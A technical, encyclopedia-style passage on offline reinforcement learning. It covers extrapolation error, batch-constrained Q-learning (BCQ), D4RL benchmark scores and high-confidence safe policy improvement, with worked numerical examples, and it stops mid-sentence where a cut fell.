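# Behavior-regularized offline reinforcement learning and safe policy improvement

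## Learning a policy from a fixed log

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a decision rule using rewards. The rule picks an action, which leads to a reward and a new situation, and training shifts the rule toward actions that bring more reward over the long run. Offline reinforcement learning (called "batch" in older papers) tries to do this using only a fixed record of past decisions, called the offline dataset or log. The learner cannot add to this log, which might be ten years of intensive-care charts or a record of everything a warehouse robot did last spring. The aim is to learn a better rule than the one that produced the log.

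To improve on the rule that produced the log, a new rule must sometimes choose different actions, for which the log offers little or no evidence. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the subject as a problem of answering "what if" questions. A learner that takes the action with the highest estimated value tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated, and it cannot try them to check. The standard remedy, behavior regularization, penalizes or limits how far the new rule moves from the old one. A related approach, pessimism, chooses using a lower estimate of value, which is reduced further when there is less evidence.

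### States, actions and values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process, which Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma)$ in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions, $P(s'|s,a)$ is the probability of each next state, $r(s,a)$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a hospital, the state would be the patient's condition as charted and the action would be a treatment. The Markov assumption is doubtful there because no chart contains everything the doctor saw.

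A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Following it produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 69 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, explains that in medicine a factor near 1 favors long-term outcomes such as survival, while one near 0 favors quick physiological improvement.

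The Q-function is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G\;\middle|\;\text{start in } s \text{ with action } a\,\right]$$

Averaging it over the policy's own actions gives the value of the state, $V^\pi(s)$. Nobody can sum an infinite series of future rewards from data, so algorithms update one estimate from the next, a step known as a value backup:

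$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P,\ a'\sim\pi}\left[Q(s',a')\right]$$

Suppose an action earned a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the current estimate at the next state is 5. The backup sets the new estimate to 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. (Many papers call this bootstrapping, a word with another meaning in safe policy improvement.) If $P$ and $r$ are known exactly, each full round of backups multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the estimates converge to the true values. A log contains $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$, but the policy being trained chooses $a'$, which may be an action that nobody took in that state. If the estimate for that action is bad, later backups spread the error to earlier states.

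Q-learning puts the largest $Q(s',a')$ in place of the average and then acts greedily, taking the action with the highest estimate. That is awkward when actions are continuous, like the torques on a robot's joints, and most of the algorithms in this field are actor-critic methods instead. They train a Q-function, the critic, alongside a separate policy, the actor. In the form that Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give, the critic minimizes its error on logged transitions,

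$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D},\ a'\sim\pi}\left[\left(r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the log and $\bar{Q}$ is typically a slowly updated copy of the critic. The actor then maximizes $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\ a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]$, and the two steps alternate.

### Online learning, imitation and the case for old data

An online learner gathers its own data with its latest policy. Many online algorithms also reuse old experience, which makes them "off-policy", but they keep collecting new data, which corrects many errors. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the critic overrates an action, the policy tries it and the lower-than-expected reward corrects the estimate. When the same code runs offline, it collects no new data, so this correction never happens.

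Imitation avoids the problem by ignoring rewards. Behavioral cloning, its simplest form, trains a policy to predict the logged action from the state, as one would train an image classifier. One weakness is that small mistakes lead the clone to states that the log does not contain, where it makes more mistakes. Levine and colleagues restate the known result that if a clone of an optimal teacher errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its expected mistakes over $H$ steps grows as $H^2\epsilon$. If the learner could visit new states and see which actions the teacher would take there, the bound would grow only as $H\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, these terms are 10 mistakes and 0.1 mistakes.

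The other weakness is that a clone can hardly be better than its teacher. Rewards and value backups let a learner combine the good parts of mediocre records. If some logged trips go from the gate to the kitchen and others from the kitchen to the garden, it can learn to go from the gate to the garden, even though no logged trip does. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, call this stitching. The approach that suits a log depends on who made it. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) matches imitation with expert data, and ordinary offline learning with data that cover the alternatives evenly.

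Medicine is the clearest case for learning from a fixed log, because clinicians will not let a half-trained policy experiment on patients. Most reinforcement learning in healthcare is therefore offline, as Zhao (2026) observes in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* developed a steroid policy on the records of 3,070 patients, checked it on 372 from a second database, and reported higher expected returns in both groups. Another sepsis project, discussed in *ABC’S of AI*, used data from more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start the drug vasopressin, and projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81. Both results are estimates from past records, so both are subject to Zhao's warning that a good score on a historical dataset is not evidence of better care. *Optimizing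 Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* adds that a policy's evaluation becomes less trustworthy the further the policy departs from what clinicians do. Staying close to past practice is therefore valuable in a hospital, apart from any benefit to the learning algorithm.

In other fields, the reason for using a fixed log is more often that collecting new data is slow or expensive. A cooking robot that has to work in every kitchen would need an enormous amount of practice for each dish, so Levine and colleagues suggest letting it reuse the data from all the dishes it has already learned. Each trial of a dialogue system takes up a person's time, while companies already record conversations between customers and staff. Recommendation services have years of logs and, as Wu and colleagues note, may deploy a new policy only rarely, after long testing.

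### A log of 100 decisions

A very small example is enough to show the failure. There is one state, four possible actions and a log of 100 decisions.

| Action | Times chosen | Estimated reward | True mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 0.50 (logged mean) | 0.50 |
| B | 8 | 0.60 (logged mean) | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 0.95 (logged mean) | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 1.2 (a network's guess) | 0 |

Each decision stands alone, so discounting and backups drop out and the Q-value of an action is simply its mean reward. The policy that made the log chose A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 and 0. Its true worth is

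$$0.90\times0.50 + 0.08\times0.60 + 0.02\times0.10 = 0.500.$$

The actual average reward in the log is slightly higher, 0.517, because both tries of C went well by chance. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two draws from an action truly worth 0.10 average 0.95 in at most about one log in eighty. But real logs contain thousands of rarely tried actions, some of which do well by chance, and taking a maximum picks those out.

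The error in D's estimated value is of a different kind. A neural network outputs a number for any input, but the log has no record of D, so nothing in training makes the network's estimate for D accurate. Extrapolation error is the general name for error in the estimated values of state-action pairs that the log does not adequately cover. D is an out-of-distribution action, meaning that the logging policy rarely or never took it in that state.

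The greedy policy picks D every time because D's estimated value of 1.2 is higher than the other three, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.95, but it earns 0. The old policy earned 0.500, and always choosing B would have earned 0.60. An online learner would have tried D, seen the result and switched to another action.

More data of the same kind does not always help. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions whose true values are 1 and 0, and whose rewards have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log contains the bad action only once, and the good action every other time. However long the log is, choosing the action with the higher observed mean loses at least 0.075 on average, because the bad action's estimate comes from a single noisy sample.

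### Behavior, baseline and cloned policies

The behavior policy is the rule, or mixture of rules, that chose the actions in the log. Wu and colleagues define it as the distribution of actions given the state in the data, so it exists even if nobody followed it. For example, if two doctors have equal caseloads and one always prescribes A while the other always prescribes B, the behavior policy prescribes each with probability one half, even though neither doctor chose at random.

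The baseline policy is the trusted policy that a new policy must not fall below. Safe policy improvement guarantees that, with high probability, the new policy is at most a stated margin worse than the baseline. The baseline is usually the behavior policy, which collected the data. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, seek a policy at least as good as the baseline that collected the data, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) treats "baseline" as this field's word for the behavior policy. But the two can differ. For example, a hospital could log the decisions of forty doctors and require the new policy to do at least as well as its written protocol.

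The behavior policy often has no known formula because people made the decisions. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) give dialogue systems, pharmaceutical tests and crop management as examples in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*. Algorithms then use a cloned policy, which is an estimate fitted to the log by imitation. Wu and colleagues choose the estimate that makes the logged actions most probable. With a handful of discrete actions, this estimate is the number of times $a$ appears in state $s$, divided by the number of times $s$ appears.

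In the log above, counting recovers the true probabilities of 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 and 0 exactly only because the example was chosen that way. If D's true rate were one in 200, a log of 100 decisions would contain no D about 61% of the time, and the clone would then assign D a probability of zero.

### How far a policy strays from the log

Keeping a policy near the data requires a measure of distance. The commonest is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions, taken under the first. For a learned policy $\pi$ and a behavior policy $\beta$ in one state,

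$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

The chi-squared divergence drops the logarithm and averages the ratio itself, minus one:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1.$$

Both are zero when the policies agree. For policies that always take one action of the worked log, they come to this (natural logarithms):

| Policy | Ratio $\pi/\beta$ | KL | Chi-squared |
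|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Always B | 12.5 | 2.53 | 11.5 |
| Always C | 50 | 3.91 | 49 |
| Always D | infinite | infinite | infinite |

Going from B to C raises KL by about half but more than quadruples chi-squared, which penalizes large ratios much more heavily. KL also depends on the order of its arguments. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta\,\|\,\pi)$ is infinite for "always B" because $\beta$ sometimes takes A and $\pi$ never does. Neither divergence takes reward into account, and B, the best action, is much further from the log than A.

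A looser constraint requires only that the learned policy stay within the behavior policy's support, the set of actions to which the behavior policy gives nonzero probability. Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework*, write this as $\beta(a|s)=0 \Rightarrow \pi(a|s)=0$. The constraint rules out D but permits C, because C appears in two records.

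These measures compare action probabilities one state at a time. Over many steps a policy also changes which states come up, and coverage, or concentrability, takes that into account. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends on each state-action pair, and $d^b(s,a)$ the share of that pair in the data distribution. The coefficient is the worst ratio,

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^b(s,a)}.$$

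Chen and colleagues use the coefficient mainly for the optimal policy. A value near 1 means the data is near-expert, so plain imitation may be enough. In the worked log, the optimal policy is "always B", so the coefficient is 1/0.08, or 12.5. Older theory required a bound on the ratio for every policy at once, but no such bound exists here because of D.

### Scores on D4RL

Many experiments in this field report results on D4RL, the collection of logs and simulators that Fu and colleagues assembled. Training uses only the log, typically about a million steps, and the finished policy then runs in the simulator, which measures its actual return. The score rescales that return:

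$$\text{score} = 100\times\frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A score of 0 corresponds to the return of a policy that acts uniformly at random, and 100 to the return of an expert. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these returns as −280.18 and 12,135.0 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Fu and colleagues trained a behavioral clone on one HalfCheetah log and got a return of 4,196.4. This is 4,476.58 above the random return, and the expert return is 12,415.18 above it, so the clone's score is 36.1.

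The "expert" varies by task. For the running and hopping robots, it is an agent trained online with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. For the traffic tasks, it is the hand-designed controller that collected the data. For the mazes with a four-legged robot (AntMaze), the expert score is an estimate of the highest possible score. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. Cloning scored 125.6 on an expert log of a robot hand hammering a nail, and −57.0 on a traffic log collected by the same controller whose performance defines 100.

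D4RL dataset names such as "halfcheetah-medium" indicate the source of the log. "Random" data come from an untrained policy, and "medium" data come from an agent whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" data contain everything that agent experienced up to the medium level, and "medium-expert" data mix expert and weaker data in equal parts. Han and colleagues still used D4RL in 2026, alongside a newer suite, NeoRL2.

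The simulator also makes it easy to use information that a fixed log would not provide. Fu and colleagues objected that earlier researchers had tuned their algorithms' settings by running candidate policies in the simulator, which a hospital could not do. They set aside separate tasks for tuning.

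## The DDPG failure on fixed data and batch-constrained Q-learning

In the worked log, one bad guess about D ruins the greedy policy. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed that a standard algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), can fail in much the same way on logs it collected itself. DDPG is an actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action for each state. The main task was Hopper, in which a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling.

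The researchers trained offline agents in three ways. For the "final buffer" log, they trained a DDPG agent online for a million steps, adding heavy Gaussian noise, $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.5)$, to its actions to make the log diverse. A new agent then learned from the whole log. In the "concurrent" experiment, two agents trained at the same time for a million steps. Only one acted, with lighter noise of $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.1)$, but both learned from its records. For the "imitation" log, the researchers trained 15 agents, kept the best five as experts, and had each record a million transitions for a new agent to learn from.

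In all three experiments, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The concurrent result is the most surprising, because the two agents used the same algorithm and data and differed only in their random starting weights and in which of them acted. The offline agent still did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while those of the acting agent stayed stable. The imitation log contained only expert actions, but the new agent soon moved to other actions that its critic overrated, and it failed to learn.

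### Three sources of extrapolation error

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three causes. One is absent data, the problem with action D in the worked log.

A two-state example from their supplement shows that expert data does not prevent this. In state 0, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and leads to state 1. In state 1, action 0 gives no reward and leads back to state 0. The other action in each state gives no reward and leaves the agent where it is. The log contains each of the best policy's two moves once. Kernel-based reinforcement learning, an older method, estimates an action's value by averaging over the logged uses of that action, with more weight on nearby states. With only one logged use per action, the estimate is the same in both states. With a discount factor of 0.99, the estimates are 50.3 for action 1 and 49.7 for action 0. The agent therefore takes action 1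 everywhere, receives the reward once, and stays in state 1 forever. Both estimates are correct for the pairs in the log, but the agent fails because it also uses the estimate for action 1 in state 1, a pair the log does not contain.

Model bias arises when outcomes are random. A backup should average over the true next-state probabilities, but the learner has only the frequencies in the log, which can be far off when there are few records. The rewards for action C in the worked log have the same problem.

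Training mismatch can occur even when the log has enough data. The critic minimizes its average error over the log, so the most common state-action pairs dominate. In the worked log, A has 90% of the weight and C has 2%, so a network can fit A well and still be inaccurate on the actions that the new policy prefers. Giving those actions more weight helps only if the log contains them.

### How errors become overestimates and spread

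These errors can go in either direction, but taking a maximum favors the positive ones. Suppose every action in a state is truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the largest averages 0.56 with two actions, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that errors from any source can cause overestimation, even if they aren't independent. Overestimates also spread more easily than underestimates, as *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) points out, because greedy selection picks them. An underrated action usually stays out of the maximum, so its error doesn't spread.

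An overestimate can be useful in online learning because it leads the agent to try something unfamiliar. In offline learning, no new outcome corrects the error, so it persists and backups carry it to earlier states.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Fujimoto and colleagues give an exact formula for this. Let $P_{\mathcal{D}}(s'|s,a)$ be the frequency of each next state in the log, and let $Q^\pi_{\mathcal{D}}$ be the value of policy $\pi$ in a world that follows those frequencies. The tabular extrapolation error is $\epsilon(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(s,a)$, a definition that *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) still uses. It satisfies

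$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'}\big(P - P_{\mathcal{D}}\big)(s'|s,a)\Big(r + \gamma\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,Q^\pi_{\mathcal{D}}(s',a')\Big) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'|s')\,\epsilon(s',a').$$

The first term is the error introduced at this step because the frequencies in the log differ from the true ones. The second is the error carried back from later steps, which shrinks only by the factor $\gamma$ at each backup. Suppose a policy is sure to reach a pair whose estimate is off by 10. Fifty steps earlier, the resulting error is $10 \times 0.99^{50}$, or about 6, if $\gamma = 0.99$, but only about 0.05 if $\gamma = 0.9$. Raising $\gamma$ to give distant rewards more weight therefore also gives distant errors more weight.

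This explains how errors spread but not why estimates diverge. For that, the estimates have to feed on each other, which can happen in a neural network because one set of weights produces them all. Take a state that always leads back to itself, where the logged action pays 1 and no action pays more. With a discount factor of 0.99, no true value can exceed 100. Suppose the network always rates some unlogged action 5% above the logged one. Each backup then gives

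$$Q \leftarrow 1 + 0.99 \times 1.05\,Q = 1 + 1.0395\,Q,$$

which never settles. Starting from zero, the estimate is about 1,190 after 100 rounds.

### A follow-up on 57 Atari games

The usual explanation, also given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the maximum selects an optimistic error and backups then spread it. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) found that this explains only part of the failure. They repeated the concurrent experiment on 57 Atari games with Double DQN, a form of deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. Double DQN uses one network to choose the next action and another to score it, which *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes as a partial fix for the upward bias. The passive twin still generally failed to learn adequately.

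To isolate the role of backups, Ostrovski and colleagues took four of the games and trained the passive twin on targets computed by the active twin. The overestimation disappeared, but the performance gap shrank only slightly. In another test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on the original's behavior by regression on observed returns, without backups. The copy's performance still collapsed. They conclude that backups amplify the failure and that its main cause is poor generalization to actions that are rare in the data. Across the 57 games, the twins' greedy actions differed in more than 75% of states on average. A small error in ranking actions can make a greedy policy choose badly, so preventing overestimation would not have been enough to fix these agents' performance.

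The same researchers also tested how much of its own experience the passive agent needed. When 10 to 20% of its training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it vanished. This is direct evidence that offline learners do worse because they get no feedback on their own choices.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning and its theorems

The remedy that Fujimoto and colleagues propose is to choose only among actions that the log contains. In tabular form, batch-constrained Q-learning changes one thing in ordinary Q-learning, the set over which it takes the maximum:

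$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in\mathcal{D}} Q(s',a')\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. In the two-state example, the only logged action in state 1 is action 0, so the agent goes back to state 0 and collects its reward again.

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that ordinary Q-learning, trained on a log, converges to the optimal values of an imaginary environment built from that log. In this environment, logged actions lead to each next state as often as they did in the log, while an unlogged action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the learner's initial estimate of its value. If the estimate for D starts at 1.2, D gives a reward of 1.2 in the imaginary environment, and always choosing D is optimal there even though it may not be in the real one.

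The main results rely on two definitions. A policy is batch-constrained if the log contains every state-action pair that the policy can reach. A log is coherent if every nonterminal next state in it is also the starting state of some record. Logs of complete trajectories are always coherent, but a random sample of single transitions may not be, and a policy could then reach a state with no permitted action.

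In a deterministic environment, an action in a given state always has the same result, so one record of a state-action pair is enough to learn it. Extrapolation error is then zero for every reward function if and only if the policy is batch-constrained. If the log is also coherent and contains the starting state, such a policy exists, and batch-constrained Q-learning converges to the best one, given the usual requirements on the learning rate and on sampling from the log. From any state in the log, that policy should therefore match or beat the behavior policy, however sparse the data. A separate theorem covers unlimited data from the environment, in which every state-action pair recurs infinitely often. The constraint then excludes nothing, and the algorithm finds the optimal policy, as ordinary Q-learning does.

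Even in deterministic environments, the learned policy can be worse than the behavior policy. The theorem compares it only with other batch-constrained policies, and a behavior policy that sometimes acts at random may not be one of them. Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, action D always gives 200, and the behavior policy takes D one time in 200 and A otherwise. Its expected reward is about 1.5. If the log happens to contain no examples of D, a batch-constrained policy can get at most 0.5.

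A bigger limitation is that the guarantee does not carry over to settings with random outcomes, such as those involving patients, customers and most physical machines. In these settings, the error is zero for every reward function only if the outcome frequencies in the log equal the true probabilities for every state-action pair the policy reaches, which may take an infinite amount of data.

### The deep version

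A robot almost never repeats exactly the same torques, so for continuous actions "in the log" has to mean "similar to actions in the log". Batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) generates such actions with a conditional variational autoencoder $G$, trained to imitate the logged actions. One network encodes a state and action as a short random code, and a second reconstructs the action from the state and the code. Given any state and a random code, the second network then produces a plausible action.

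To act, BCQ samples $n = 10$ candidate actions from the model. A perturbation network $\xi$ adjusts each candidate by at most $\Phi$ in the direction that the critic favors, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest estimate:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{\tilde a_i}\; Q_1(s,\tilde a_i), \qquad \tilde a_i = a_i + \xi(s,a_i), \quad a_i \sim G(s).$$

The adjustment lets the policy reach good actions near the sampled ones without drawing very many samples. BCQ is behavioral cloning with one sample and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning when both are unlimited.

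Training uses two critics, $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, that share one target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_i \Big[\lambda \min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',\tilde a_i) + (1-\lambda)\max_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',\tilde a_i)\Big], \qquad \lambda = 0.75.$$

Slowly updated copies of the networks compute the right-hand side. The extra weight on the lower estimate penalizes disagreement between the critics, which tends to be larger where data is scarce. Suppose the critics give one candidate 10 and 6, and another 7.5 and 7.3. The first has the higher average (8 versus 7.4), but the second has the higher weighted value (7.35 versus 7.00), so the target uses the second.

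Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on three simulated robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, with the same settings throughout. In addition to the three earlier experiments, they made a log of 100,000 transitions from an imperfect demonstrator, an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and had Gaussian noise, $\mathcal{N}(0, 0.3)$, added to its other actions. Behavioral cloning, DDPG and a version of DQN all did poorly on this log. BCQ clearly outperformed the noisy demonstrator, so it had learned to separate good actions from bad ones. It was the only method that matched or beat the behavior policy in every experiment, and its value estimates stayed stable. Behavioral cloning did best on the clean expert log.

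Two further tests support the idea that the action constraint matters. On the imitation log, increasing $\Phi$, which lets the policy move further from the sampled actions, lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable. The researchers also trained a policy to choose actions on which 4 or 10 separate critics agreed. This kept the value estimates stable but did not hold the policy to the expert's actions, and it performed worse than BCQ. With slightly different settings, however, BCQ's own value function sometimes became unstable on the concurrent HalfCheetah task after 750,000 or more iterations. Fujimoto and colleagues suspected that the generative model was producing actions unlike those in the log. BEAR, a close successor, replaces the perturbation step with an actor trained to stay near the generative model.

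### How general is the failure?

DDPG can learn from some fixed datasets. On two simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, it learned successfully from 5,000 steps of random behavior, which was enough to cover those environments.

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019), in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made a broader objection. They repeated the final-buffer experiment and added TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses the lower of two critics. Offline TD3 clearly outperformed the DDPG agent that had collected the data, and did about as well as BCQ without constraining its actions. They also trained agents on 60 Atari games from logs of 50 million transitions per game, each covering the whole training run of an online DQN agent. Scores for each game were scaled so that a random agent got 0% and the fully trained online agent got 100%.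 The median offline score was 83.4% for the original DQN algorithm, 111.9% for the same algorithm with a newer optimizer, and 123.8% for their own method, which trains on random mixtures of many value estimates.

These results show that the DDPG failure is partly specific to DDPG, and that a large and varied log can make up for the lack of feedback. But they rely on a lot of data, and in a test on five games, performance fell drastically when the agents had only 1% of the log. Agarwal and colleagues also reported each agent's best score during training, which they found by running the agent in the game. They acknowledge that a truly offline learner could not decide when to stop training this way.

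Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested algorithms on the opposite kind of log, with 10 million transitions from a single, partly trained policy in each of nine Atari games. They chose this setup because deployed systems often run one policy for a long period. Standard algorithms, including Agarwal and colleagues' method, did poorly. A discrete-action version of BCQ did best in all nine games, but in most of them it only matched the behavior policy with its exploratory noise removed. The researchers described this as closer to robust imitation than to real offline learning. Restricting the agent to logged actions protected it from the failure, but the log had little variety, so it contained few actions better than the behavior policy's usual choices.

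### Why one appearance in the log is not enough

In the worked log, batch-constrained Q-learning rules out D, which has no records. It then picks C, which has the highest remaining estimate, 0.95. C's true value is 0.10, so the new policy earns far less than the old policy's 0.500. The theorem does not apply because the rewards are random, and two records give little information about a random reward.

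A longer log can make this mistake more likely. The behavior policy takes C 2% of the time, so a log of 10 decisions has about an 18% chance of containing C, and a log of 100 has about an 87% chance. Once C appears, the constraint permits it, and one or two lucky outcomes can give it the highest estimated value. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) found this pattern in a simple test environment. Success rates of earlier methods fell as the log grew and began to include rare events, and recovered only when the log was very large.

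The discrete version of BCQ partly addresses this problem. It permits an action only if the cloned policy's probability for it, divided by the probability of the most likely action, exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In the example log, this ratio is 0.08/0.90 = 0.089 for B and 0.02/0.90 = 0.022 for C. A threshold of 0.05 excludes C and keeps B, which earns 0.60. A threshold of 0.1 excludes both and leaves only A, which earns 0.50.

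But the ratio measures how common an action was, not how much evidence there is about it. In a log of 100,000 decisions with the same proportions, C would have 2,000 records, enough to estimate its value accurately, but its ratio would still be 0.022. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) instead sets a threshold on the number of records, and *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* found SPIBB robust to rare transitions when the behavior policy is known.

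## High-confidence policy improvement: testing a new policy on old data

Batch-constrained Q-learning limits the actions a new policy can take, but its guarantee does not hold when outcomes are random. Another safeguard is to search for a better policy freely, then test it on data that the search did not use. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) turned this idea into an algorithm. The user chooses a minimum acceptable return $\rho_-$, such as the current policy's estimated return, and an error rate $\delta$, such as 5%. The algorithm outputs either a new policy or "No Solution Found", in which case the old policy stays in use. It outputs a policy whose true return is below $\rho_-$ with probability at most $\delta$.

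### Reweighting old returns

The test has to estimate the new policy's return from trajectories that the old policy produced. Importance sampling does this by giving more weight to trajectories that the new policy would produce more often. If $\beta$ is the old policy and $G(\tau)$ is the return of trajectory $\tau$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[G] = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau|\beta)\,\frac{\Pr(\tau|\pi)}{\Pr(\tau|\beta)}\,G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\tau)\,G(\tau)\big], \qquad w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\beta(a_t|s_t)}.$$

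The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the environment behaves, but those factors are the same under both policies and cancel. The average of $w(\tau)G(\tau)$ over the log is therefore an unbiased estimate of the new policy's expected return. Computing it requires the old policy's action probabilities but no model of the environment. Thomas and colleagues assume that each trajectory comes with the policy that generated it, but a hospital's records usually would not include that policy.

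In the worked log, "always B" gives each of the eight B records a weight of 1/0.08 = 12.5 and every other record a weight of 0. The estimate is

$$\frac{8\times12.5\times0.60}{100}=0.60,$$

which is correct. For "always D", every weight is 0, so the estimate is 0 instead of the network's 1.2. More generally, if the old policy never takes some action that the new one takes, importance sampling underestimates the new policy, because Thomas and colleagues rescale returns to lie between 0 and 1.

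An unbiased estimate can still be far off, so the test uses a lower confidence bound. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one. If $n$ independent values with the same mean lie between 0 and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ that mean is at least

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n X_i - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For "always B", the weighted rewards can be as high as 12.5. Even if all 100 records are used for the test, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.60 − 12.5 × 0.122, or about −0.93. This is below the old policy's value of 0.500, so the old policy stays in use even though B is better. With the same averages, the test would need about 23,400 records for the bound to reach 0.500.

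### A tighter bound

Hoeffding's bound suffers because it depends on the largest possible weighted return, even if nothing close to it ever occurs. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015), the same three researchers derived a bound that avoids this. They cap each weighted return at a threshold $c$, setting $Y_i=\min(X_i,c)$. Capping can only lower the mean, so a lower bound for the capped values also holds for the original ones. With one threshold for all trajectories, the bound is

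$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}-\sqrt{\frac{2\,\hat\sigma_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\hat\sigma_Y^2$ is the sample variance of the capped values. A low cap discards real reward, while a high one increases the middle term. The researchers choose $c$ using a twentieth of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

One experiment compared 95% lower bounds using 100,000 trajectories of mountain car, a standard problem where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest observed was about 316, but the largest possible was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a bound of −5,831,000. An existing bound that uses the sample variance gave −129,703, and Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest observed value, gave 0.055. The new bound was 0.154.

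*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also tries two approximate bounds. Student's t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed. The bootstrap (unrelated to baseline bootstrapping) estimates the average's distribution by resampling the data 2,000 times. Both usually need less data, but their error rates can exceed $\delta$, so Thomas and colleagues call the resulting algorithms "semi-safe".

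Suppose every B reward in the worked log is exactly 0.60. The t-test bound for "always B" is 0.26, still too low, and the capped bound is below zero. With a larger log, the t-test bound would be high enough to accept "always B" at about 1,100 records, and the capped bound at about 4,250.

### Searching on one part, testing on the other

If the algorithm tested two policies on the same data, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of accepting a bad one could approach 10%, and a real search compares far more than two policies. Thomas and colleagues therefore use one fifth of the trajectories to choose a single candidate, then test it once on the other four fifths.

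For each policy, the search predicts the lower bound that the test would produce. If that prediction is at least $\rho_-$, the policy's score is its estimated return. Otherwise, its score is the predicted bound. With few trajectories, however, the search tends to find a policy that scores very well on the data used for the search but fails the test.

To reduce this overfitting, the researchers restrict the search to mixtures of the old policy $\pi_0$ and a new one,

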